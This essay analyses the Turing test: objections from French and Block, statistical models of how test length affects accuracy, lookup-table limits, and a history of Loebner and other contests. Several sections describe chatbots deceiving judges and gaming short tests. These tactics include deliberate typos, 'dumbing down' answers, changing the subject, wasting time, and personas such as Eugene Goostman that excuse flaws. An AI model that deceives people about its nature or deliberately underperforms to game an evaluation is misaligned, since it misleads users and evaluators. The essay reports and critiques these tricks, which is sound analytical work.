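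Turing replied that the objection need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. On this view, passing is evidence of intelligence, but failing is not evidence against it. He also expected the machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

Hayes and Ford think this requirement turns the project into building "an artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner contest deliberately mistyped words, then backspaced at human speed to correct them. Steve Worswick, who wrote the chatbot Kuki, told Bawagan that he has to "dumb down" his entry each year. If someone asks for the population of Norway, an exact, immediate answer would reveal that Kuki is a program, so he might have it pause and guess under 10 million.

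Turing's reply answers the charge that the test is unfair to machines, but if failure means nothing, researchers can't use the test to find out what a machine lacks. Hiding a machine's strengths also takes effort that they could put into something useful. Hayes and Ford go further and say that the test can't measure partial progress at all, which seems too strong, since win rates of 21%, 36% and 56% measure by degrees how human a machine seems. But a researcher interested in ability would learn more from giving the machine problems to solve.

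### Questions that only a human life prepares you for

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argued that the test is so hard that only something that had lived like a human could pass. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's philosophers agree to certify that something can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail. French thinks the Turing test similarly detects human intelligence but misses any other kind.

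The psychologist based his argument on what he called subcognitive questions, which probe the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". Some questions ask for ratings from 0 to 10, such as how good "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places.

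The interrogator first puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people, then asks both witnesses the same questions. The witness whose answers are closer to the sample's averages is probably the human. French argued that a machine that had never played in a pile of leaves or hugged a teddy bear would lack the right associations, and that nobody could program them all in. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he again concluded that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test.

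French argued that these questions can't be banned as unfair, because questions about analogies, jokes or poetry depend on the same associations, and a test without such questions would have little to do with intelligence.

*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, a reply to French, proposed that a computer with no body could find suitable answers in the statistics of a very large collection of text. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse tested this method by asking what lawyers are like. People rated lawyers as most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, while the program put computers, cats and telephones at the top and slimeballs and bastards near the bottom.

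French and Labiouse showed that this program failed, but they didn't show that text can't supply the associations. People often write about teddy bears, leaves and lawyers, and a better method might recover much more from that text. The machine also doesn't need to match the average perfectly, because individual people don't. If a typical person's ratings are 2 points away from the average and the machine's are 1.5 points away, French's interrogator will pick the machine as the human.

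French's prediction therefore depends on how closely machines can match human ratings, which experimenters could measure. The five-minute games don't settle whether the prediction is right, because most interrogators made small talk, and about four questions per witness were too few to collect a set of 50 ratings.

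## Why length matters, and when it does not

With an hour, an interrogator could get through all 50 of French's questions. Two more general arguments also favour longer tests. First, a statistical clue that is too weak to settle anything after four questions may settle it after fifty. Second, a machine could in theory pass a short test by looking up every reply in a table of memorised answers. These arguments are independent and support quite different lengths.

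### Small clues add up

Suppose an interrogator scores every answer out of 100 for how human it sounds. People's answers average 56 and the machine's average 50, both with a standard deviation of 20. The averages are 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3, standard deviations apart, a measure of separation that psychologists call d-prime (d′). The two sets of answers overlap so much that an interrogator who sees one answer from each witness, and judges the witness with the higher-scoring answer to be human, is right only 58% of the time.

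Now let the interrogator ask both witnesses more questions and add up each one's scores. After n exchanges the expected gap between the totals is n times as large, but the random variation is only √n times as large, because high and low scores partly cancel out. For an ideal interrogator,

accuracy = Φ(d′ × √(n ÷ 2)).

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns 0 into a probability of 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The formula divides n by 2 because both witnesses' scores vary.

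At the pace of the five-minute games, about four questions to each witness, an hour would allow 48.

| Exchanges with each witness | d′ = 0.1 | d′ = 0.3 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 58% | 76% |
| 4 | 56% | 66% | 92% |
| 8 | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| 48 | 69% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 76% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With a d′ of 0.3, the machine wins 34% of games after four exchanges and 7% after 48. It would meet a 30% pass mark in the short test and fall far below it in the long one, although its answers are just as good in both.

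Passing the longer test is therefore stronger evidence that the machine's answers are similar to a person's. If ideal interrogators are right no more than 55% of the time after four exchanges, d′ can be at most about 0.09. If they do no better after 48 exchanges, d′ can be at most about 0.03.

The same reasoning applies to a two-party test. The ideal interrogator, who knows how humans usually sound, is right 73% of the time whether they ask a single witness 16 questions or two witnesses eight each.

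### When more questions don't help

The formula assumes that there is a difference to find, that each exchange brings new evidence, and that the interrogator uses all of it correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real game.

If people and the machine give the same range of answers, d′ is zero and accuracy stays at 50% however long the conversation lasts.

Repeating the same sort of question also limits what an interrogator can learn. Some people write stiffly whatever the subject, so the tenth answer about hobbies mostly repeats what the first one revealed. Suppose the scores of any one witness have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. Then n exchanges are worth only

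n ÷ (1 + 0.2 × (n − 1))

independent ones. A hundred exchanges are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than five. With a d′ of 0.3, accuracy never gets past 68%. An hour of small talk could be worth little more than a few minutes of it, while changing the subject or the kind of question would help much more.

Some judges don't use the evidence they have. An interrogator who decides after four exchanges and then just chats is still right only 66% of the time at the end of the hour. If half of all interrogators guess at random, average accuracy can't exceed 75%, however long the tests last. Long tests may make the problem worse, because judges get tired and human witnesses get bored.

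A longer conversation makes a judge less accurate if the judge reads a clue the wrong way round. For example, a judge might take slang as a sign of humanity when the machine uses more slang than the person does. In the formula, this makes d′ negative. At a d′ of −0.3, accuracy falls to 27% after eight exchanges and to 2% after 100.

A longer test can make it easier for a machine to pass. In the five-minute games, interrogators were right only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt. If they reached that figure in four exchanges and kept misreading the witnesses at the same rate, they would be right about 2% of the time after an hour. That is probably too pessimistic, since something said in the hour might change their minds, but there is no guarantee of this because nobody tells them during the game that they are wrong.

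### Many tests or one long one

Computer scientists have a related idea called an interactive proof, in which a sceptic tests a claim by asking random questions. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Bradford and Wollowski, 1994) applied it to Turing's game.

Their example uses graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. An agent claims it can tell whether two graphs are the same graph drawn differently. The interrogator takes two graphs that are not the same, secretly picks one, scrambles it and asks which one it was. An agent without the ability can only guess, so its chance of getting through n rounds is 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds.

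A bluffer takes much longer to expose in conversation. One wrong answer refutes the agent's claim about graphs, but a person might give almost any answer in a chat. With a d′ of 0.3 per exchange, an ideal interrogator is right only 75% of the time after ten exchanges.

Bradford and Wollowski conclude that the Turing test can separate people from machines with as much certainty as anyone wants, provided that human intelligence includes machine intelligence and that no machine with limited resources can simulate human intelligence. The second condition is a big one, because whether a machine can simulate human intelligence is roughly what people hope to learn from the test. If one can, the interrogator does no better than chance (a d′ of zero).

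Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses the idea differently. He wants to know when a sample of conversations shows that a machine has a general ability to respond sensibly. Imagine every possible sequence of questions. A machine has the general ability, by his example definition, if it would respond sensibly to more than half of them. Draw k sequences at random and pass the machine if it does well on more than three quarters. The chance of passing a machine that lacks the ability is then less than

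e^(−k/16).

With 100 tests, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 tests about 1 in 10²⁷. For 300 tests, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. This error doesn't affect his argument, because the formula gives an upper limit and the true chance is far smaller.

In Shieber's account, most of the evidence comes from the number of separate tests, and each needs to last only a minute. Sixty one-minute conversations take as long as a single hour-long one, but they test the machine on sixty different openings, whereas the hour-long conversation is only one sample, however impressive it is.

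The calculation requires random, independent questions, which real judges don't ask. Shieber notes that judges who build on what they have already learned could in theory make far fewer mistakes. They could also make more mistakes. In what he calls a "cooked demo", the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine handles well, and an onlooker can't tell. So a transcript of an hour-long conversation is weaker evidence for someone who reads it than for an interrogator who chose the questions.

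Shieber also describes a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges are talking to a person, so the program could keep going for a week. A longer test would not expose it, so the organisers have to cut the machine off from other people.

### A machine that has memorised every answer

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle hold a ready-made response to every possible input, as Shieber recounts in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981).

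To build Block's machine, programmers write out every conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's half sounds sensible, perhaps by imagining what one person, whom Block calls Aunt Bertha, would say. The interrogator types a message. The machine searches its list for a conversation that begins with that message and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

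Block imagined a machine that only matches text but would pass any test of up to an hour. He concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes some practical conditions for such a program to pass. If the program imitates a person called Aunt Bertha, it should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table has to store the timing of each reply as well as the words. The test needs a fixed time limit, because a finite table eventually runs out. The judges also mustn't compare notes, or they may discover that the same questions always get the same answers.

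The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the interrogator can type only ten different messages, the table needs 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, because the right reply depends on everything that came before. With m possible messages and n turns, it needs about mⁿ replies, so doubling the length of the conversation squares the size of the table.

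Real interrogators can type far more than ten messages. McDermott limits them to 500 characters at a time, mostly from a list of 10,000 common words, and still estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. For comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being roughly the smallest distance that has a meaning in current physics. The replies to the first message alone wouldn't fit. Fifty exchanges would need about 10^18,350 replies. (McDermott writes 10^17,500, but his own figures multiply to the larger number.)

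### How long could a table last?

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates the longest test that the largest physically possible lookup table could pass. He assumes that people talk at 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A conversation then carries β = 16.7 bits per second, so there are about 2^(βt) different conversations of t seconds.

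The table needs at least one bit of storage for each of them. If its storage fills a sphere of radius r, it can hold αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them. Setting 2^(βt) equal to αr³ and taking logarithms gives the longest test the table can survive:

t = log₂(αr³) ÷ (kβ).

The extra term k accounts for the number of one-way trips signals make between the interrogator and the store. Shieber sets it to 1 for the lengths below.

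He assumes that the table can store one bit in every Planck-sized volume, which he calls a gross overestimate, and that it fills a universe with a radius of 6.9 billion light years. A table that size could sustain a conversation for only 36.6 seconds.

Even 36.6 seconds is too long. Nothing travels faster than light, so storage more than 36.6 light-seconds away couldn't affect the conversation before it ended. Excluding that storage makes the table smaller, which shortens the longest test it could pass and so excludes more storage. Repeating the calculation gives a limit of about 27 seconds. Some results in quantum gravity suggest that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume, which would lower the limit further.

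| Size and density of the table | Longest test it survives |
|---|---|
| Whole universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| Only what light can reach during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, with the surface-area limit | 18.1 seconds |
| One-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One-mile radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row has a remotely realistic storage density. It also fits Shieber's plain-language summary, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), which gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds".

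The result barely depends on the size of the universe, because the formula uses the logarithm of that size. A universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. At Shieber's rate of conversation, a table for a five-minute test would need about 10^1,505 bits, and a table for a one-hour test would need about 10^18,062.

Shieber counts seconds of fast, varied speech, and people type more slowly, so his figure doesn't apply directly to typed tests. McDermott observes that the machine's own lines don't add to the number of entries, because they follow from what the interrogator has typed. The number therefore depends on how much the interrogator types and how hard it is to predict.

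The universe-sized table could handle about 610 bits, or 610 characters from the interrogator at Shieber's estimate of one bit per character. The five-minute games allowed messages of up to 300 characters, so four long questions would be enough to exceed its capacity. But four questions of 30 characters each make only 120 bits, or about 10³⁶ likely conversations. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a table with 100 bits for each reply would be smaller than the Earth. Building it would still be impractical, but the size of the universe no longer rules it out, so Shieber's argument doesn't apply when an interrogator spends the five minutes on a few short questions.

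### Is "possible in principle" enough?

Defenders of Block can reply that their machine never had to fit in the universe. It only had to be possible in principle.

Pruss (2024) similarly argues that a machine can pass a test lasting a couple of hours. In the example, Alice is a typical person who wins the game about half the time against other people. If there is a fact about what she would answer to every possible sequence of questions, a machine that gave those answers would do as well as she does.

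In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses a lookup table to answer people who think that no computer could ever pass. Suppose that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. Because this generous limit is finite, a finite table could hold the right response to every possible conversation, and a computer could follow it. Anyone who says that passing is impossible therefore has to argue that it would take far too much time or memory.

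The lookup table's size grows exponentially with the length of the test, but a compact program might need only a little more memory for each extra minute. Aaronson says there is no compelling evidence that every successful program must grow as the table does, and little hope of proving it with current mathematics. If compact programs can pass, lengthening the test hinders them far less than it hinders the table.

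Shieber grants that the table is logically possible. He claims only that the laws of physics rule out a machine that uses one, so we needn't worry that a machine that has passed the test works this way. Block had suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, which would let the whole table fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter can be divided.

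I think Block's machine refutes the claim that passing logically guarantees intelligence, regardless of the machine's size. But it only slightly weakens the claim that passing is good evidence of intelligence, because the strength of that evidence depends on what might actually be giving the answers.

McDermott objects to Block on different grounds, denying that the table is obviously stupid. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. In an hour, the model could pass through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could turn it into an enormous table that behaves identically. McDermott sees the table as an "optimized" version of the model and thinks that if we credit either with mental states, we should credit both with the same ones.

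This shows that the question of the table's intelligence is less settled than Block supposed, but does not resolve it. McDermott himself argues that if actors wrote all the replies in advance, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay. One could similarly say that any thinking in his optimised table belongs to the model it came from.

Shieber's limit rules out only machines that store a reply to every possible conversation, so it doesn't exclude a program with a few thousand stored replies and ways of dodging everything else, which is how many contest chatbots worked. Block speculated that a mixture of small tables and tricks might do as well as most people. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the table that far without doing real research on language and reasoning, and he puts the burden of proof on those who say it can be done. Shieber says only that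 he has answered Block's objection and that some other argument could still show that passing is not enough.

### Why an hour?

An hour has no special importance in either argument. McDermott uses an hour throughout his paper but adds that "some other arbitrary time limit" would do. In the statistical model, accuracy rises smoothly as the test gets longer, with no point at which the test becomes long enough. A complete table of memorised answers fails within a minute of varied talk, so that argument gives no reason to prefer an hour to five minutes of busy questioning.

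The statistical argument favours an hour over five minutes only if the same interrogator asks equally good questions in both. Accuracy depends on the number of exchanges multiplied by the square of d′. A skilled interrogator whose questions separate people from the machine with a d′ of 1 is 92% accurate after four exchanges. A passive interrogator whose questions have a d′ of 0.1 is only 69% accurate after an hour of 48 exchanges. To catch up, the passive interrogator would need 400 exchanges, which would take more than eight hours at the same pace.

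Passing a five-minute test with a skilled interrogator is harder than passing a one-hour test with a passive one. If the interrogator only types "go on" once a minute for an hour, a machine could get through the test with a 60-line script that any decent storyteller could write.

### What only a long conversation tests

In the model, an hour-long conversation is just a larger number of separate answers. But a longer conversation has a further advantage, because some evidence appears only when an interrogator compares answers with one another.

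Consistency is the clearest example. Four answers form 6 pairs, while 48 form 1,128. If each pair of a machine's answers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a contradiction, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 0.6% after four answers and 68% after 48. People contradict themselves too, so the interrogator needs to look for contradictions that a person would be unlikely to make, such as saying they have children and later saying they have none. It helps to press the witness on earlier answers. Bradford and Wollowski compare the test to an oral examination, in which the examiner can challenge a weak or unusual answer and see whether the rest of the story holds up.

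A test of memory needs some time between telling the program a fact and asking about it. McDermott imagines a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and warns that there will be a question about it later. A pure lookup table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. An ordinary program can store the name in one place and insert it when asked, which takes much less space and would pass this check. A better check would be to mention in passing that Pradeep's sister is afraid of dogs, and half an hour later ask what present to buy her.

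Language models usually receive the earlier conversation again before each reply, so an hour of typed chat need not be hard for them to remember, and they may remember it better than the human witness does. An interrogator could try to identify the machine by asking for the exact wording of something said 40 minutes earlier, though a well-prompted machine would claim to have forgotten.

Learning takes several turns even when it goes well. McDermott mentions a judge and a witness who agree on a code for typing moves and then play several games of noughts and crosses. The judge could also invent a new rule, correct a mistake the witness makes, and see whether the witness repeats it a few games later. With only four questions, the judge would barely have time to explain the rule.

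## How chatbots gamed short tests

A program can game a short test with replies that keep the judge unsure until time runs out. It faces only a few questions, so it doesn't need to learn a new rule or remember that someone's sister is afraid of dogs. Programmers found several ways to write such replies long before language models existed, and some of their programs got scores that people announced as a pass.

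### Turning the question back

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in 1964 and 1965, modelling it on a kind of therapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. The program looks for a key word or pattern in the user's message and fits part of the message into a prepared reply. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) reprints a conversation in which a user writes that a boyfriend "made me come here". ELIZA swaps the pronouns and returns "Your boyfriend made you come here." When the user mentions a mother, ELIZA returns a question about the family. If it finds no match, it prints a stock reply such as "Please go on."

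Many early users of ELIZA believed they were talking to a person, and some asked to be left alone with it, sometimes for hours. Users who weren't checking whether ELIZA was human did not find out by talking to it for longer.

A judge who is checking for pronoun swapping can expose it very quickly, because it goes wrong in sentences that the programmer didn't expect. In a 1991 contest, a judge complained to an ELIZA-style program that it was making things difficult, and ended the complaint with "aren't you?" *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reports that the program's reply ended "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?"

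### A character that excuses bad answers

Kenneth Colby's program PARRY simulated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists read transcripts of typed conversations with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. The usual explanation, which Shieber repeats, is that paranoid patients often ignore questions or say something unrelated, so the program's failures looked like symptoms.

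Weizenbaum replied with a parody, announcing a model of an autistic patient that responded "not at all" and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. His picture of autism was crude, but he made a good point about test design. If the human witness also says nothing, the judge has no evidence to tell the two apart, even after an hour.

Psychiatrists found PARRY's sentences plausible, so its result was some evidence that the program could simulate paranoia, but very weak evidence that it could hold a conversation.

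The psychiatrists only read transcripts. A judge who could ask questions would probably have done better, since even a suspicious patient's refusals usually relate to the question. Asking about things the illness doesn't affect would also help. More time would be useful only if the judge spent it on questions like these.

### Whimsical conversation, 1991

At the first Loebner Prize contest, the organisers used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. They planned to use six programs and four human witnesses, with about 15 minutes for each conversation. Computer faults then removed two of the humans, and press deadlines cut the conversations to about seven minutes. Each judge talked to all eight witnesses, ranked them from least to most human, and drew a line in the ranking to separate the machines from the people.

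Two rules protected the programs. Judges had to keep to a single topic for each witness, such as dry martinis or Shakespeare. They also had to talk as they naturally would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The organisers and referees had trouble working out what this allowed. One suggestion was to imagine talking to a stranger on a plane. Asking whether Washington has any zoos would then be fine, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket would be a trick.

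Joseph Weintraub's program, PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic. Shieber points out that this is a style, not a topic. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke to "lift the clouds", the program produced a stock line about how everybody talks about the weather, then asked why the judge needed to tell it about being ready for some fun. An answer like that would have hurt the credibility of a program meant to discuss Burgundy wines, but here it could pass as whimsy. The judge could also give the program credit when it happened to print something good, such as a comparison between whimsical conversation and a knight's moves in chess.

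Five of the ten judges classified PC Therapist as human. A program of Colby's that discussed relationship problems fooled two judges, and one that simulated a seven-year-old fooled one. The judges therefore mistook programs for humans in 8 of 60 verdicts (13%), and most of those mistakes were about PC Therapist. Three judges also mistook a human witness, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

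The scoring may have helped the programs a little. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the computer faults there were exactly two, so anyone who took Clay for a machine had to call at least one program human. Shieber thinks this might explain one or two of the mistakes. The contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, replied that three of the five judges fooled by PC Therapist had ranked it above at least one human, which the position of the line can't explain.

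PC Therapist passed the Turing test in 1991 by the 30% standard that people later applied to Eugene Goostman. Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass, but apparently stopped after the prize committee threatened to sue.

The ban on trickery was probably a bigger obstacle to exposing the program than the lack of time. Three of the program's printed replies have time stamps 61 to 85 seconds after the judge's message, so seven minutes left room for only five or six replies. With more time, the judges would have seen more of its mistakes, but they could have excused those as whimsy too. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and then suggested repeating a question several times, but both were against the rules.

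### Changing the subject

A program that can't answer a question can respond with a question or a joke instead. Elbot, which won the Loebner contest in 2008, had a stock of jokes about being a robot. IOL, a South African news site, reports that when a judge asked how it was going, Elbot said it had poured milk instead of oil over its breakfast, and the breakfast rusted. Its maker, Fred Roberts, said that Elbot tried to dominate the conversation to avoid subjects it couldn't handle. A programmer could prepare for a judge's reply to a joke about breakfast.

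ALICE, which won the contest three times, had lists of questions for the same purpose. *Suzette, the Most Human Computer* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2011) explains that a user who claimed to be an accountant would get one question after another about accountancy. The questions made the program seem interested in the user, although it ignored the answers.

Extra time doesn't necessarily expose this trick. In 1989 Mark Humphrys, a student in Dublin, left a program called MGonz running on his university account. When it couldn't interpret a message, it insulted the sender. According to Christian, a stranger in Iowa argued with it for almost an hour and a half, at one point complaining that it sounded like a robot. An insult needs to fit only the previous message, so the program could continue the quarrel without keeping track of what had been said. The argument lasted longer than the one-hour test,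 but it wasn't a Turing test, because the stranger wasn't a judge and had no reason to expect a machine.

When a chatbot changes the subject, a judge has a better chance of exposing it by refusing the new topic, rephrasing the original question, and referring back to something said earlier. Even one unexpected remark may be enough to expose it. In the 1997 contest, a program called Catherine kept a judge happily discussing the Clintons and the Whitewater scandal. When the judge then said goodbye and asked whether "she" needed some water before the next round, Catherine answered with disconnected phrases, including a line from *My Fair Lady*.

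### Using up the clock

In 1996 a program asked a judge to tell it a joke. When the judge refused, the program told one about a dog that limps into a bar in a cowboy hat. The judge wrote that it wasn't funny, and by the time the program started another joke, three minutes had passed.

A longer test directly reduces this problem, because three minutes is 60% of a five-minute test but only 12% of a 25-minute one. Letting the judge interrupt also works. By 2009 the Loebner software sent each keystroke as the witness typed it, and Christian notes that a judge could cut off a witness who rambled.

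### Typing errors

PC Therapist made fake typing errors, as many later programs did. In the knight's-move reply, it wrote "nparticular" for "particular", which looks like a hurried typist's mistake.

Adding typing errors to a chatbot's replies hides its perfect spelling but doesn't improve a bad answer. A longer conversation gives the judge more errors to examine, and they may differ from the ones people make when typing. But few judges would bother to check, and it is quicker to ask the witness which word it meant. Most people could answer that easily, while the programmer would have to prepare the chatbot for the question.

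### Did longer rounds help?

The Loebner contest ran for almost thirty years with several time limits. The table shows the finals for which the length and some result are available. From 2004 to 2011, each judge compared a program with a human witness.

| Final | Time for questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 7 minutes per witness, restricted topics | Best program fooled 5 of 10 judges |
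| 2004–2007 | More than 20 minutes per pair | No program won the silver medal |
| 2008 | 5 minutes per pair | Best program fooled 3 of 12 judges |
| 2009 | 5 minutes per witness | Programs fooled none of 4 judges |
| 2010 | 25 minutes per pair | Best program fooled 1 judge |
| 2011 | 25 minutes per pair | Programs fooled none of 4 judges |
| 2011, junior contest | 10 minutes per pair | Programs fooled none of 4 judges |

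The length of the rounds varied over the years rather than steadily increasing. Shah (2009) describes the finals of 2004 to 2007 as unrestricted conversations of "twenty-plus minutes" with judges who included AI specialists, journalists and philosophers, among them Ned Block. No program won the silver medal, which required fooling at least half the judges in a longer version of the test.

For the 2008 final at the University of Reading, the organisers cut the time to five minutes, following Turing's forecast. Each judge had to question both witnesses in that time, leaving about two and a half minutes for each. According to Christian, Elbot did best, fooling 3 of 12 judges (25%), and one more would have taken it past 30%. A program that fooled judges 25% of the time in the long run would still fool four or more out of twelve about 35% of the time, so Elbot might easily have "passed" that day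 without being any better.

In 2009 the judges had five minutes with each witness, one after the other, and the programs fooled nobody. The extra minutes may have helped the judges, but so may the human witnesses. Christian, who was one of these witnesses, prepared for months because he thought the people in the 2008 transcripts were dull. When a judge asked one of those people why he hadn't used public transport, he answered "i chose not to". In one five-minute conversation Christian made 1,089 keystrokes, while the program he was competing against made 356.

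Luck could also explain the difference. A program that fooled a quarter of judges would fool none of four about 32% of the time.

The organisers raised the time to 25 minutes in 2010, but a program called Suzette still fooled a judge. He repeatedly asked who it was voting for in the election for governor of California, and it kept avoiding the question. Bruce Wilcox, who built Suzette with Sue Wilcox, had programmed it to detect repeated messages. It first asked the judge to stop, then gave angry replies, and finally gave resigned, bored ones. The judge thought these were a person's reactions.

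Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010) quotes Wilcox's remark that the human witness in the same round was confusing and vague. Repeating a question would have exposed many earlier chatbots, which gave the same answer every time, but it failed against Suzette because Wilcox had prepared for it. Asking about something new would probably have worked better, since a programmer can write a reaction to repetition much more easily than a correct answer to every question.

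The 2011 contest also had a junior version, with judges aged 12 to 14. According to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), they had only 10 minutes per round and still identified the machine every time, as the adult judges did. But the adults ranked Rosette as the most human program, while the children ranked it last.

These results don't show how much length matters, because the programs, judges and human witnesses changed as well. The best scores came from 1991 and 2008, when judges had seven minutes or less with each witness, as one would expect if short tests are easier to game. But the programs failed completely in the short rounds of 2009 and the junior contest, so the tricks don't always work in a short test.

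### Cleverbot's 59.3%

Cleverbot, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, stores what people type to it and reuses their lines when they seem to fit. Wilcox and Wilcox put its collection at 45 million lines. Each line may sound human, since a human wrote it, but the lines come from thousands of people and often contradict one another.

In September 2011 Carpenter entered Cleverbot in a test at Techniche, a festival in the Indian city of Guwahati. Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011) describes 30 volunteers who each typed for four minutes, half of them with Cleverbot and half with a person. An audience watched the conversations on large screens and voted along with the volunteers, according to New Scientist, as quoted by Know Your Meme. Cleverbot scored 59.3% and the humans 63.3%, from a total of 1,334 votes.

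According to Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test*, the voters rated how humanlike each conversation seemed on a scale from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counting as a pass. Cleverbot's 59.3% is then an average rating of about 5.9, though some reports took it to mean that 59.3% of voters believed Cleverbot was human. On that reading, with equal numbers of human and machine witnesses, the voters' accuracy would have been (63.3 + 40.7) ÷ 2, or 52%, barely better than guessing. But the average doesn't show how many people Cleverbot fooled, because it would be nearly the same if every voter gave a 6 or if six in ten gave a 10 and the rest gave a 0.

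The large number of votes adds limited evidence because the voters were all rating the same few conversations. Each of the 30 conversations received about 44 votes, so one lucky exchange could have raised dozens of ratings. Most voters were only watching and could not ask questions. The real people scored only 63.3%, which suggests that the audience had trouble recognising people as human. Including a weak program like ELIZA would have shown whether they could recognise a machine at all.

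The Kurzweil Library's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011) quotes Huma Shah, who asked whether the participants had ever used a chatbot. Someone who had would know what to look for. When one reader of Slashdot's *Has Cleverbot Passed the Turing Test?* (2011) told the public version of Cleverbot to remember the colour green and then asked which colour it was, it answered "purple".

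Cleverbot had done much worse at Exeter ten weeks earlier. To choose finalists for the 2011 Loebner contest, the organisers gave every program the same 20 questions, such as whether an ant or an anteater is larger. One question asked for the name of a friend mentioned a few questions before. Twelve staff and students then voted on which of nine programs gave the most humanlike answers. Cleverbot came sixth with 10.6% of the vote, and Eugene Goostman came eighth with just under 7%.

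The festival used a more powerful version of Cleverbot than the public one, so the program at Exeter may have been weaker. Still, the set questions removed its main advantage, which was that people didn't hold it to a topic.

### Eugene Goostman

The programmers Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen created Goostman as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who speaks English as a foreign language. Like PARRY, the chatbot has a persona that excuses its flaws, in this case its limited knowledge and poor grammar. It also changes the subject, as Elbot did, by making jokes and asking a lot of questions.

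At the Royal Society event in June 2014, Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations. The University of Reading, which organised the event, announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. Kevin Warwick, a professor there, stressed that the conversations were unrestricted.

Ten out of 30 is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 51%, so the result is consistent with a program that fools only one judge in five. If two of the ten judges had decided differently, the score would have been 27% and there would have been no announcement. Under the stricter rule that a win rate must not be significantly below 50%, Goostman would have narrowly failed, since judges guessing at random would pick it 10 times or fewer in about 4.9% of such experiments.

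Within days, the computer scientist Aaronson published *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, in which he asked a public version of the program some easy questions. He first asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger. The program said it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It said a millipede has "just two", though Chernobyl mutants might have as many as five. When he asked about an ant, it repeated the camel answer word for word.

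Aaronson had sent four questions by then, about as many as a typical interrogator asks each witness in a five-minute test. He needed questions with obvious answers and had to refuse to be distracted when Goostman asked about his job, but he didn't need an hour. His Mount Everest question is much like the breadbasket question, which the 1991 rules treated as a trick.

Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, found the same weakness with arithmetic. Goostman could add two and two when asked directly. When Kurzweil described putting two marbles in a bowl and adding two more, it said there were "not too many" and it had forgotten the exact number. It gave the same answer about three boxes with two marbles in each. It also kept asking where Kurzweil lived after he had told it.

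Judges can also test the character's backstory. One of Aaronson's readers asked Goostman in Ukrainian where he lived, and the chatbot didn't understand. A boy from Odessa should be able to read that question, even if being 13 and foreign may excuse his bad English.

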